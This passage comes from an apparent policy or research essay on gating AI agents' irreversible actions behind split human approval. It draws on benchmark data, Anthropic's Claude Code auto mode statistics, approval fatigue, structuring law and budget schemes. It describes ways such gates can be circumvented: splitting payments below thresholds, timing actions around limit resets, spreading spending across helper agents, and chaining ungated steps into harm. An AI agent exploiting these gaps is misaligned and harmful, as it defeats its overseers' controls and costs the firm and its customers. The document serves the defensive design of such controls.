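
Coding benchmarks from 2026 come closer to full fragmentation, because each agent sees only its own half of the assignment. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same code and let them exchange messages. On average, the pairs succeeded 30% less often than one agent adding both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The agents sent vague or late messages and sometimes broke their agreements.

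*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a simplified version of the paper's tasks, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants it sorted in descending order. A single agent can easily write one sorting command that does both. Two agents that don't know of each other may each replace the same command with a version that meets only one request, and the two versions then conflict. The table shows how often the final code met both requests. Some pairs of requests needed changes to the same lines of code, while others only needed the two changes to fit a shared interface.

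| Arrangement | Competing requests met | Shared-interface requests met | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sees both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.14–1.17 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42–1.43 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.12–1.18 |

Messages recovered little of the loss and cost more. Working in turn recovered most of it, because the second agent could read the first agent's finished code. On the shared-interface tasks, this gain was statistically significant in all six set-ups with other models, but not with Claude Opus 4.8. Confined splitting resembles the last row more than the two above it, because an approver also receives a finished proposal. An approver's job is easier than the second agent's, however. The second agent had to write code, and in 23% of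 hand-offs on competing requests it overwrote much of the first agent's work. These experiments imitate developers who make separate requests, though, not a principal who withholds authority for safety.

The loss also depends on how well the agents are organised. On 47 pairs of *CooperBench* features, *Relic* (2026) reports that a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26, two ordinary peers completed 13, and two peers in a better-designed organisation completed 28. With so few pairs, 28 is not clearly better than 26, but the improvement over 13 is large. If builders learn to coordinate agents this well in general, the loss from full fragmentation will shrink, and confined splitting will have less of it to remove.

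For now, a principal loses little by leaving ordinary work with one agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested a main agent that could hand parts of a large programming job to helpers. On randomly drawn tasks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Helpers were more useful on hard tasks, but their average gain on those tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, as single agents checked their own work for longer before stopping. So confined splitting can avoid a loss that ranges from nothing to more than half of an agent's successes, and is largest where the parts of a job depend on each other. The principal has to weigh that saving against the overhead of the gate.

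### How rare irreversible actions are

The best available estimate of how often agents act irreversibly comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or sending a message) that customers' agents had made through its public interface. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

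Both percentages come from Claude's labels. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' records. The checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. That figure may also include actions that no one approved, because giving the agent its instructions counts as involvement. Claude also could not reliably tell real work from tests, so some of the calls that looked irreversible may have had no effect on anyone.

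The sample is narrower than its size suggests. It covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to reverse. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, long coding sessions with hundreds of small edits count for more than short jobs that end in a single payment. Anthropic also had to judge each call without seeing what a series of calls would do together. The 0.8% covers only one of the three triggers in confined splitting. A gate would also have to stop high-impact and resource-acquiring actions that someone could undo, which nobody has counted.

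Even at 0.8%, irreversible actions may not be rare from the point of view of someone waiting for a job to finish. Suppose a task takes 100 actions, and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible. The chance that the task contains at least one is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true share of tasks that include one would be lower. But an agent that rarely acts irreversibly could still have to stop for approval in a large share of its longer tasks.

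### Reviewing 1,000 actions

Take 1,000 actions, of which 8 are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's estimate. A classifier decides which ones need approval. It catches 95% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 992. The number of requests is then

8 × 0.95 + 992 × 0.02 = 7.6 + 19.8 ≈ 27

Only about 28% of these requests concern an irreversible action. If an approver spends five minutes on each, the whole batch takes about 137 minutes. The table shows how much of that time goes to false alarms.

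| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Requests | Share that are irreversible | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27.4 | 28% | 137 minutes |
| 0.5% | 12.6 | 61% | 63 minutes |
| None | 7.6 | 100% | 38 minutes |

Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.5% of harmless actions saves more than half of the approval time without missing any more irreversible actions. There are 124 harmless actions for every irreversible one, and with these numbers false alarms outnumber real catches once the classifier wrongly flags more than about 0.77% of harmless actions. At 2%, most requests sent to approvers are unnecessary.

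If two human approvers each read for five minutes, review takes 274 minutes of staff time in the first row and 126 in the second. Replacing one approver with an AI reviewer would halve both figures.

Two or even four hours of review is modest if the 1,000 actions replace a week of an engineer's work, but it is large relative to the agent's own running time. At ten seconds per action, the agent needs about 167 minutes for the whole batch. If it had to wait through one five-minute review for each request, the job would take 1.82 times as long with 2% false alarms and 1.38 times as long with 0.5%. Gooen's formula for a concentrated safety tax gives the same results, but only if f is the share of actions the gate stops (2.7% or 1.3%), not the 0.8% that are truly irreversible.

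Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a real classifier of this general kind, part of the approval system for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check, since its user can review and undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no judgement and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons at length about the same evidence before deciding.

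On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

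By the same calculation, the fast filter would send approvers about 92 requests per 1,000 actions, which would take one person more than seven and a half hours to read. The full system would send about 11, which would take 53 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because the classifier is built to flag actions the user didn't authorise, not every irreversible action. But they suggest that developers can already reach the low false-alarm rates that make premise 3 plausible, if they accept more misses.

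A false alarm can also be handled without a person. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A human is brought in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so most false alarms cause only one retry. This works well when the agent was about to delete a folder it could have renamed, but not when the task itself is to send a contract, which has no reversible substitute. At worst, a false alarm ends the task, as happened in 11.1% of ordinary tasks in the 313-case benchmark.

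### When rare actions are still expensive

The review time above counts only the minutes an approver spends reading. Waiting for an approval may also delay the whole job if the remaining steps depend on it. An agent that requests approval at eleven at night may lose nine hours waiting for a five-minute review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives the same reason for moving away from approving each action, that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

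Split approval lengthens this wait because the agent must wait for the slower approver. Suppose two approvers respond independently, each after 30 minutes on average, and their response times follow an exponential distribution (many quick answers and a few very slow ones). The slower of the two then takes 45 minutes on average. If the agent stopped completely for each of the 27 requests in the example, it would be idle for more than 20 hours, although each approver would spend little more than two hours reading. With 13 requests, it would still be idle for more than nine hours.

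An agent can avoid much of this delay by working on something else while it waits, or by asking for several approvals at once, though how much that helps depends on the task. The software company's agent can fix a second bug while two people review the first deployment, but it can't test how customers react to that deployment until the reviewers approve it. The wait will also matter more as agents work unattended for longer. The median Claude Code turn, the time the agent works before it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is often still at the keyboard. But Anthropic found that turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

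Some agents act irreversibly most of the time. Anthropic doesn't report the share of irreversible calls by industry, and it could vary widely around the overall average of 0.8%. Outside software, no field accounts for more than a few per cent of all calls. If 40% of the calls in a field with 2% of the total were irreversible, that field could account for the entire 0.8%.

Suppose a payments agent does have that share, so 400 of its 1,000 actions move money. With the same classifier as before, which catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%, the approvers receive 380 real requests and 12 false alarms. At five minutes each, one person would need almost 33 hours to read them. A better classifier would save only one of those hours, by removing the false alarms, because the other requests are the agent's real work. Snapshots and delays can reduce the number of actions that need approval. One approval could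 also cover many small payments, but then the approvers would no longer judge each payment. For an agent like this, confined splitting takes about as much staff time as having staff approve every high-stakes action.

Even when gated actions are few, most of the job's value may depend on them. A drafted refund is worth nothing to the customer until the money arrives, and a bug fix helps nobody until the company deploys it. If the software company's agent deploys forty times a day and two people each read every deployment for five minutes, they would together spend almost seven hours a day on deployments alone. The share of actions that pass without approval therefore overstates how much of the safety tax confined splitting removes. A principal should ask how much later the finished result arrives and how much that delay reduces its value.

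### Approvers who stop reading

The calculation so far treats every review as equally careful. People who receive many similar requests tend to approve them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command or file change, and Anthropic reported that they accepted 93% of these prompts. That figure has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August and updated in October.

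Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether users would catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session the firm replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

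The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own company's data, because nothing they owned was at risk. The study also comes from the company that sells the classifier, and it covered only one type of prompt.

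Anthropic's counts show that an inattentive second approver adds little. The classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11.0%), and the testers stopped 6 of those. If either could block a command, the pair would miss 110, or 10.4%. The testers added so little because they approved nearly everything, not because they shared the classifier's weaknesses. The correlation between the two sets of misses is only about 0.09, far below the 0.5 in the earlier examples.

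Gating more actions, or accepting more false alarms, adds reviews and may also make each review worse, which would weaken the gate's protection. This is hard to notice because an approver can go a long time in which every approval turns out to have been right. Suppose one irreversible action in every 100 is a serious mistake. With 2% false alarms, an approver would meet one such mistake in about 360 requests. Even with 0.5%, it would be only one in about 165.

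Confined splitting should cause less fatigue than a prompt for every command, because approvers see far fewer requests and each one concerns something important. Some evidence suggests that people take such requests more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% shows that they read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they notice.

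Anthropic responded to fatigue by replacing most of the human approvals with a classifier system called auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, which is close to the list in confined splitting. But a single classifier gives the approval, so authority is not split. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company could combine auto mode with confined splitting by letting auto mode handle most of the work and requiring a second approver, with different information, for the actions on that list.

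There is also evidence from real use, though it is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. As for the burden, the payroll-software company Gusto found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of its sessions.

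### When competition loosens the gate

An approval gate only works if users leave it on. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without asking. The tedium of the prompts was enough to make users do this, even without pressure from competitors.

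Competition adds a financial reason. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than other users. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a firm that kept the older prompts would submit a fifth fewer. It probably didn't, since keen users are likely to switch first. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value. The older prompts ask about almost everything, while confined splitting asks much less often, so it should reduce a firm's output much less.

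Whether a firm keeps even a cheap gate depends on who would pay for the harm. Suppose a gate needs two human approvers at $1 a minute each, which comes to $274 per 1,000 actions in the earlier example. It prevents $600 of harm on average, but 70% of that harm would have fallen on customers and strangers. The gate is worth having for society as a whole, but the firm spends $274 to save $180, so it is better off without it. If the firm cuts its false alarm rate to 0.5%, the cost falls to $126, which is less than it saves, and it will keep the gate voluntarily. These amounts are all invented, but they show how a better classifier can sometimes make a law requiring the gate unnecessary.

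The pressure to loosen a gate is strongest where rivals offer nearly the same product, customers notice delay at once, and serious accidents are rare. Suppose a gate prevents one disaster every 20 years on average. A firm that removes it has about a 78% chance of getting through the next five years without one. During that time, it will look faster than its competitors and just as safe. Similarly, in Jensen and colleagues' model, close races lead developers to cut corners when safety is burdensome.

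Some customers, though, want the gate, and for them it helps to sell the product. A bank, for example, may refuse to buy an agent that can move its money alone. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for its enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer's company that faced both pressures. Its engineers hated watching for approval prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions altogether too dangerous for security and legal reasons.

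Legal liability makes the firm bear more of the harm. In the example, if courts made it pay for half of the $600 instead of 30%, the gate would save it $300, so it would keep the gate even at a cost of $274. Liability works less well for the largest accidents because a firm can't pay damages greater than its assets, so it may treat a billion-dollar disaster as no worse for itself than bankruptcy. Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to the agent's action, which is another reason to keep good approval records.

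Common rules address a different part of the problem, because no firm loses customers by having two parties approve an action if every competitor has to do the same. The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification has this effect within its narrow field. But a rule can't easily ensure that approvers pay attention. Firms would still compete on speed, and those under pressure could meet the requirement with approvers who sign within seconds. A regulator could expose careless approval by requiring firms to test their approvers with known-bad requests and report how many the approvers catch.

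Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific forms of oversight, and that requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but its data on fatigue support the claim. It also found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

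That argument is good against gating every action but weaker against gating a short list. A user who interrupts an agent halfway through a bad edit loses a few minutes of work, but interrupting it just after it has deleted the only copy of a database is too late to save the data. A common rule would therefore work best if it covered only actions that monitoring can't correct and left firms free to supervise the rest as they like.

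## Harm that adds up from many small actions

A short list of gated actions reduces the work of approval because the agent does everything else alone. Premise 4 is that an agent cannot do serious harm through those ungated steps. This can be false if the agent repeats a small action many times. Suppose the software company lets its agent issue refunds and pay suppliers, and gates only payments of $1,000 or more. The agent could make forty payments of $900, totaling $36,000, without requesting approval, although a single payment of $36,000 would have gone to two approvers.

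### The gap below a threshold

A gate that checks actions one at a time compares each with a threshold T. It doesn't limit the number of actions, so n actions just under T can add up to almost n × T. Lowering the threshold makes each ungated action smaller but still doesn't limit the total. If the company gated payments of $100 or more, an agent could still move $36,000 in 400 payments of $90, and approvers would have many more ordinary requests to read. Only a threshold of zero would prevent this, and every payment would then need approval.

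Human staff can take only so many small actions because each one takes time. A clerk might need an afternoon to enter forty payments by hand, and a colleague may ask what they are for. At ten seconds per payment, an agent enters all forty in under seven minutes.

Small actions can add up to serious harm even when the agent isn't avoiding the gate. After an outage, forty customers might each have a fair claim to a $900 refund. Every refund follows company policy, but the finance director would have wanted to decide on the total. A wrong price in a spreadsheet could lead the agent to overpay forty suppliers. Several agents might also each pay part of the total without information about the others. In the earlier sum, all this harm counts toward U, so more careful approvers would not reduce it.

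### How US law adds up cash

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer can try to avoid the report by bringing the money in smaller amounts, which lawyers call structuring. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes this a crime if the customer does it "for the purpose of evading" the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, even if the cash never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

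Another rule applies even without evidence of purpose. eCFR's *Aggregation*, from the online edition of the same regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches, and it totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into his own account and later that day $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows that he made both deposits, it must report $11,000.

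A limit on daily totals can miss activity spread over several days. A 1988 Treasury ruling, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 103—Administrative Rulings*, concerns a customer who used cash every day to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 in cashier's checks. Five such days come to at least $45,000, but no single day exceeds the limit. The ban on structuring can still apply, but only if somebody notices the pattern and can infer the reason for it. The eCFR rule on carrying money across the border combines the two approaches. It normally applies to the total a person carries in one calendar day, but if they spread the money out to evade the report, it applies to the total over any number of days.

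For agents, automatically adding up payments is the more useful approach. It is hard to establish why a model made a particular payment, and the threat of prison doesn't deter software, but a company can calculate a total without relying on intent or deterrence.

### Split purchases and split projects

US government officials may make small purchases without asking for competing quotes if the price looks reasonable. The limit for these micro-purchases rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, under a rule in the Federal Register (2025). Checking prices below that limit may cost more than the overcharging it would catch, according to the *FAR Overhaul* text on commercial purchases, part of a rewrite of the government's procurement rules. For the same reason, splitting AI agents' authority only for irreversible and high-stakes actions lets them take small actions without separate approval.

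The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids officials from splitting a requirement that exceeds a threshold into smaller purchases merely to use simpler procedures or avoid the rules for larger ones. In the codified rules, this ban is at section 13.003(c)(2) of *Part 13* (2026). A rewrite of the regulation moves it to 12.001(d) for commercial products and services and, in its *FAR Overhaul* text, to 13.001(c) for other purchases. Virtually all agencies have already adopted the rewrite through formal deviations from the codified rules, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The government proposed permanent versions of Parts 12 and 13 on 18 September 2026 but gave no date for the final rules.

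Agencies that need to make many small purchases can set up a blanket purchase agreement, which works like a charge account with a supplier. The agreement must limit the size of each purchase and name the people who may order. It can also cap the total over a stated period, and officials must review it at least once a year. Approvers at a company could authorise an agent's routine payments in a similar way, by agreeing in advance to a supplier, a maximum payment and a monthly total.

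Environmental law faces the same problem with construction and land use. Many countries require a study of the likely damage before a project above a certain size can go ahead, so a developer might present one large estate as four small ones to avoid the study. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for setting size thresholds, for peat extraction among other things, without preventing developers from splitting projects to get around the law. Even when nobody is evading the law, many small peat works with different owners can together destroy a bog while each stays below the threshold.

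### Deciding what is related

The rules in each of these fields add related acts together and compare the total with the threshold, but they define "related" differently. The cash rule combines acts involving the same person, the purchasing rule combines those for the same requirement, and environmental assessment combines those that affect the same place.

None of these tests is easy to apply. A bank can add up only the deposits it knows belong together, and FinCEN has had to issue guidance on businesses with a common owner. In purchasing, suppose an office buys $12,000 of chairs in March and another $12,000 in June. A reviewer can't tell from the receipts alone whether the office split a $24,000 requirement. It did if it knew in March that it would need both lots, but the purchases were proper if it needed the second lot only because it unexpectedly hired more staff in May.

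A company has to make the same choice when it decides which of its agents' payments to add together. The table compares four ways of keeping totals in three situations.

| Separate total for each | Forty refunds by one agent after an outage | One $9,000 bill paid by ten agents in parts | Unrelated bills paid by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Added together | Not added | Added together |
| Payee | Not added | Added together | Not added |
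| Task | Added together if the refunds are one task | Added together if the agents share a task | Not added |
| Bank account | Added together | Added together | Added together |

Payments should be added together in the first two situations but not in the third. A total for the whole bank account catches both dangerous cases, but it also raises a false alarm when many unrelated bills arrive on a busy day. Totals for each task look more precise, but someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If the agent decides, it also controls which payments the gate adds together. A company can keep several totals at once and gate any payment that would push one of them over its limit.

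### The budget condition in *Bounded Agents*

Muruaga calls authorising each action separately "structurally insufficient" for agents, and builds running totals into the check that comes before every action. The check runs outside the model and has six parts. The action goes ahead only if it passes all of them:

1. **Identity.** The agent is a verified member of the chain that leads from the person who started the task, through any agents to which others have passed work, to the tool.
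2. **Scope and budget.** The agent has permission for this type of action on this data, the action doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier ones, and it keeps the session within every budget ceiling.
3. **Context.** The request belongs to this particular task, with these parameters and this version of the policy.
4. **Approval.** If the action's impact score is above the threshold, it has a valid approval that nobody has used before.
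5. **Evidence.** The system can write a record of the action. If the log is unavailable, the action does not run.
6. **Intent.** The action fits the purpose that someone declared at the start of the session.

Forbidden combinations cover different kinds of steps that are harmful only together, while the budget limits repetition. Its six ceilings cover how many times agents may pass work on, the total blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains, and the cost of computing. Not all of these are totals. The ceiling on data sensitivity, for example, applies to each action individually. The system sets the ceilings when the session starts, and the agent cannot negotiate them. The system suspends any action that would exceed a ceiling.

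None of the six ceilings is in dollars, so the software company would have to add a dollar ceiling for payments. Payments could count toward the ceiling on irreversible effects, but five payments of $1 would use up as much of it as five payments of $900.

The system also has to deduct each amount in one uninterrupted step before the action runs, or two simultaneous payments could both spend the same $900. Wu and colleagues' single-use grants address the same problem for approvals. On an idle laptop, the whole check took no more than about a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, not counting network delay.

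### The sixth payment

Suppose the company adds a daily limit of $5,000 on payments without approval. The agent can make five payments of $900, which total $4,500. A sixth would bring the total to $5,400, so the gate stops it. The sixth payment is from the right agent, for the right task, and too small to need approval on its own, so it would pass every other part of Muruaga's check.

If ten agents each have a daily limit of $5,000, together they can move $45,000 a day in payments of $900. The limit therefore has to apply to all of them together, and the simplest way is to set it on the bank account they pay from. Dividing the $5,000 equally would leave each agent with $500, too little for a $900 payment. A shared limit allows five such payments a day in total, but one busy agent may use it up early and leave the others waiting.

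The same difficulty arises when an agent hands work to helpers. In Muruaga's scheme, a helper's ceiling can't be higher than that of the agent that delegated to it, and whatever that agent has already used counts against the helper too. Muruaga proves that under these rules, the possible damage never grows from one link in the chain to the next. But the proof covers only a single chain, not the combined total of several helpers working for the same agent. By default, the blast-radius ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value with each hand-over. If the company applied that figure to money, an agent with an untouched $5,000 limit could start ten helpers with limits of $3,500 each. Each helper could make three payments of $900, for a total of $27,000, unless they all shared one account-wide limit.

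The period of a limit matters as much as the amount. With only a daily limit, the original forty payments still go through over eight days. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent can make five payments just before and five just after, moving $9,000 within minutes. Counting over the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this, and a monthly limit of $20,000 would stop the payments after the 22nd. The totals must also carry over between sessions. Muruaga's scheme keeps its state for one session, so it would need a lasting record to track actions across sessions.

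### What tight limits cost

A limit set well above normal use rarely interrupts work, but it also allows more harm. Suppose the company's ordinary small payments total $4,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A limit of $5,000 would interrupt ordinary work on about 40 of the year's 250 working days, a limit of $6,000 on about six days a year, and a limit of $7,000 on about one day in three years. Raising the limit from $5,000 to $7,000 would therefore remove nearly all the delay, but the agents could wrongly pay out $2,000 more in a day. Real payments are less regular, because many bills arrive together at the end of the month, so a company should set its limits from its own records.

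Muruaga's experiments don't show how much budgets alone reduce task completion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, across 949 test cases in simulated workplaces, the complete six-part check lowered the share of tasks the agent finished by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when it simulated a human's approval for those actions. With simulated approvals, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% in banking but hardly changed in travel booking. Some of this loss may come from the budget, but the other conditions also stop actions.

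Work can continue after an agent reaches a limit. In confined splitting, the sixth payment can become a gated action, and the two approvers can see the five payments before it, information that was missing when each payment was checked alone. They might approve only that payment, or raise the day's limit to $8,000 if the outage explains the refunds. But if they raise the limit every afternoon without reading the list of payments, the company pays for reviews that give it little protection.

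### Harm that nobody can add up

Limits on totals work well when the harm grows roughly in proportion to something a computer can count. Money is the clearest example. Computing time is another, and capping it also limits one way of acquiring resources. A company can limit how many messages its agents send to each customer, or how many customer records they read in a day. These counts only approximate the harm, since a hundred records may hold a hundred email addresses or one patient's complete medical history.

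Other harm has no common unit in which to total it. Suppose the software company's agent makes 300 small repairs over a year. Each repair works and passes its tests but adds a minor workaround, and by December no engineer understands the product well enough to maintain it without the agent. Counting the edits would not reveal this harm, because 300 harmless edits would give the same count.

Muruaga attempts a common unit by giving each resource a blast score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of much the same factors as the impact score. In the paper's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14 and a production database 0.88. If every change used up that much of the budget, seven calendar edits would count for 0.98, more than one change to the production database. The scores rank resources sensibly, but that doesn't make their sums meaningful. A ceiling low enough to prevent a second database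 change would also stop an assistant from rescheduling fifteen meetings.

For harm of this kind, a company can review the accumulated result instead of a total. Once a month, two engineers who did not work with the agent could compare the code with the previous month's copy and try to explain how the changed parts work. They would also have to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. Krakovna and colleagues met this problem when they measured side effects relative to a starting state. The review takes skilled people many hours, and because it happens after the changes have run, it helps only if the company can still reverse the gradual decline.

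## Harm that comes from combining different steps

A running total can catch forty payments of $900 because they are all payments, but it can't catch harm that comes from combining different steps, each of which the agent is supposed to take. Accountants have long guarded against a simple version of this problem. In a purchasing department, adding a new supplier to the books, approving its invoice and paying it are all routine. But a person who can do all three can invent a supplier, approve its invoice for work nobody did, and collect the money.

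The software company's agent could cause the same loss without bad intent. Suppose a stranger sends an invoice and the agent mistakes them for a real supplier. It adds the stranger to the books, matches the invoice to a current project, approves it and pays it. Each step looks correct given the one before, and the amount is ordinary.

### Routes with and without a gate

Whether confined splitting can prevent such a loss depends on where the gated actions lie in the chains of actions that lead to it. A harm is reachable if some chain of actions leads to it from the company's present situation. The table shows four such chains. In this example, the company gates the first payment to any new bank account and the sending of customer files to outsiders. The agent may read contracts and answer customers' emails on its own.

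| Harm | Route | Gated action on the route |
|---|---|---|
| A false supplier gets paid | Create supplier → approve invoice → pay | Pay |
| A false supplier gets paid | Change a real supplier's bank details → pay | Pay |
| One customer learns another's prices | Read contract → send the contract file | Send the file |
| One customer learns another's prices | Read contract → answer a question by email | None |

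Both routes to the false supplier end in a payment that needs approval, so the approvers have a chance to stop the loss however it began. The prices can leak without any approval. If the agent has read one customer's contract and another customer asks whether anybody pays less, an ordinary helpful reply discloses the first customer's price.

We can test for a bottleneck by removing the arrows for gated actions and finding the set F of situations the agent can still reach from the start. Every route to a harm h passes through a gate exactly when h is not in F. The harms in F make up the term U in the earlier sum.

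A computer can run this test quickly once somebody has drawn the graph. But no company can draw all of it, and a single overlooked arrow can leave a route open. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it adds a tool. If it later lets the agent buy gift cards, for example, money can leave without a bank payment to a new account. Working backwards from each harm is more practical than checking combinations, because 50 tools give 117,600 ordered sequences of three different tools, while there may be only a handful of ways for money to leave the company.

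A harm plausibly has a bottleneck when one particular system has to carry it out. Money usually leaves through a bank, new code reaches customers through a deployment server, and the last backup disappears only when the storage system deletes it. Harms without a bottleneck more often work through information and people. An agent can disclose a secret in pieces over several emails. It can also send a manager slightly slanted reports for a year, leading the manager to make a bad decision and carry out the harmful act. This sorting is based on how such systems work rather than on counts of real cases.

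### What the approver can see at the gate

A bottleneck guarantees only that someone reviews the action. The person approving the payment to the false supplier sees an ordinary amount, a registered supplier and an approved invoice, and all of that is accurate. A request that shows only the payment leaves out the warning sign, which is that the agent itself registered the supplier and approved the invoice an hour earlier.

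The effect on the approvers' error rate can be large. Suppose they let through 10% of payments that are wrong on their face, but 90% of those that are wrong only because of earlier steps. If a quarter of bad payments are of the latter kind, the approvers let through

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%

of all bad payments, three times what a test with obvious mistakes would suggest. Adding the supplier's history to the request would probably help more than adding another approver who sees the same screen.

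Gating every step wouldn't solve the problem either. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that under the attestation scheme, an agent can still reach a harmful goal through governed steps that are each legitimate. Human institutions have the same gap, since a physician can write a formally correct prescription for an improper purpose. Security researchers have also found that restrictions can get lost when agents combine tools or pass work to one another.

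Signed receipts, which prove that earlier actions happened, solve only part of this problem. To catch the false supplier, the hub must check that the agent did not create the supplier, and an agent that did create it could leave out the receipt. The hub would have to search its own log, but that log covers only gated actions, and creating a supplier isn't one. So the company has to log some steps that it doesn't gate.

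Salfeld-Nebgen recommends prescribing the workflow when safety depends on the order of the steps or how they are done. This works for tasks with a known correct order, such as a clinical protocol. For most other work, it would take away the freedom to plan that agents are meant to keep when authority is split only for irreversible and high-stakes actions.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

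A different approach is to regulate sequences of actions, which doesn't require anyone to predict which combination will be harmful. Osogami (2025) argues for this in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. According to Osogami, developers can leave plainly dangerous actions off the list of actions an agent can take, so each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances, and a few of them together are probably harmless too. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are harmless when a capable planner has chosen them to work together.

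Osogami objects to two other measures that regulators could use. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but agents increasingly get their planning ability from computation done while they run. Penalties for side effects, such as relative reachability, require observing the state of the world, which is impossible outside simple settings, whereas an agent's own actions are easier to record.

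The simplest version of the proposal limits how many consecutive actions an agent can take alone. Regulators would allow T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. At the limit, the agent would have to consult a human. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and their safety evidence. They could count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other systems, and leave out the agent's internal reasoning. When agents work together, the limit would apply to a graph that joins all their actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that advance the same outcome by chance, without communicating.

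Tests of short sequences can miss harm that appears only in longer ones. In the false supplier example, creating a supplier and approving its invoice pays nobody, and approving and paying an invoice from a real supplier is normal business. An agent could therefore pass tests of every two-step sequence and still cause harm by doing all three steps. Testing every longer sequence soon becomes impractical, because 20 kinds of action can form 3.2 million five-step sequences and 64 million six-step sequences.

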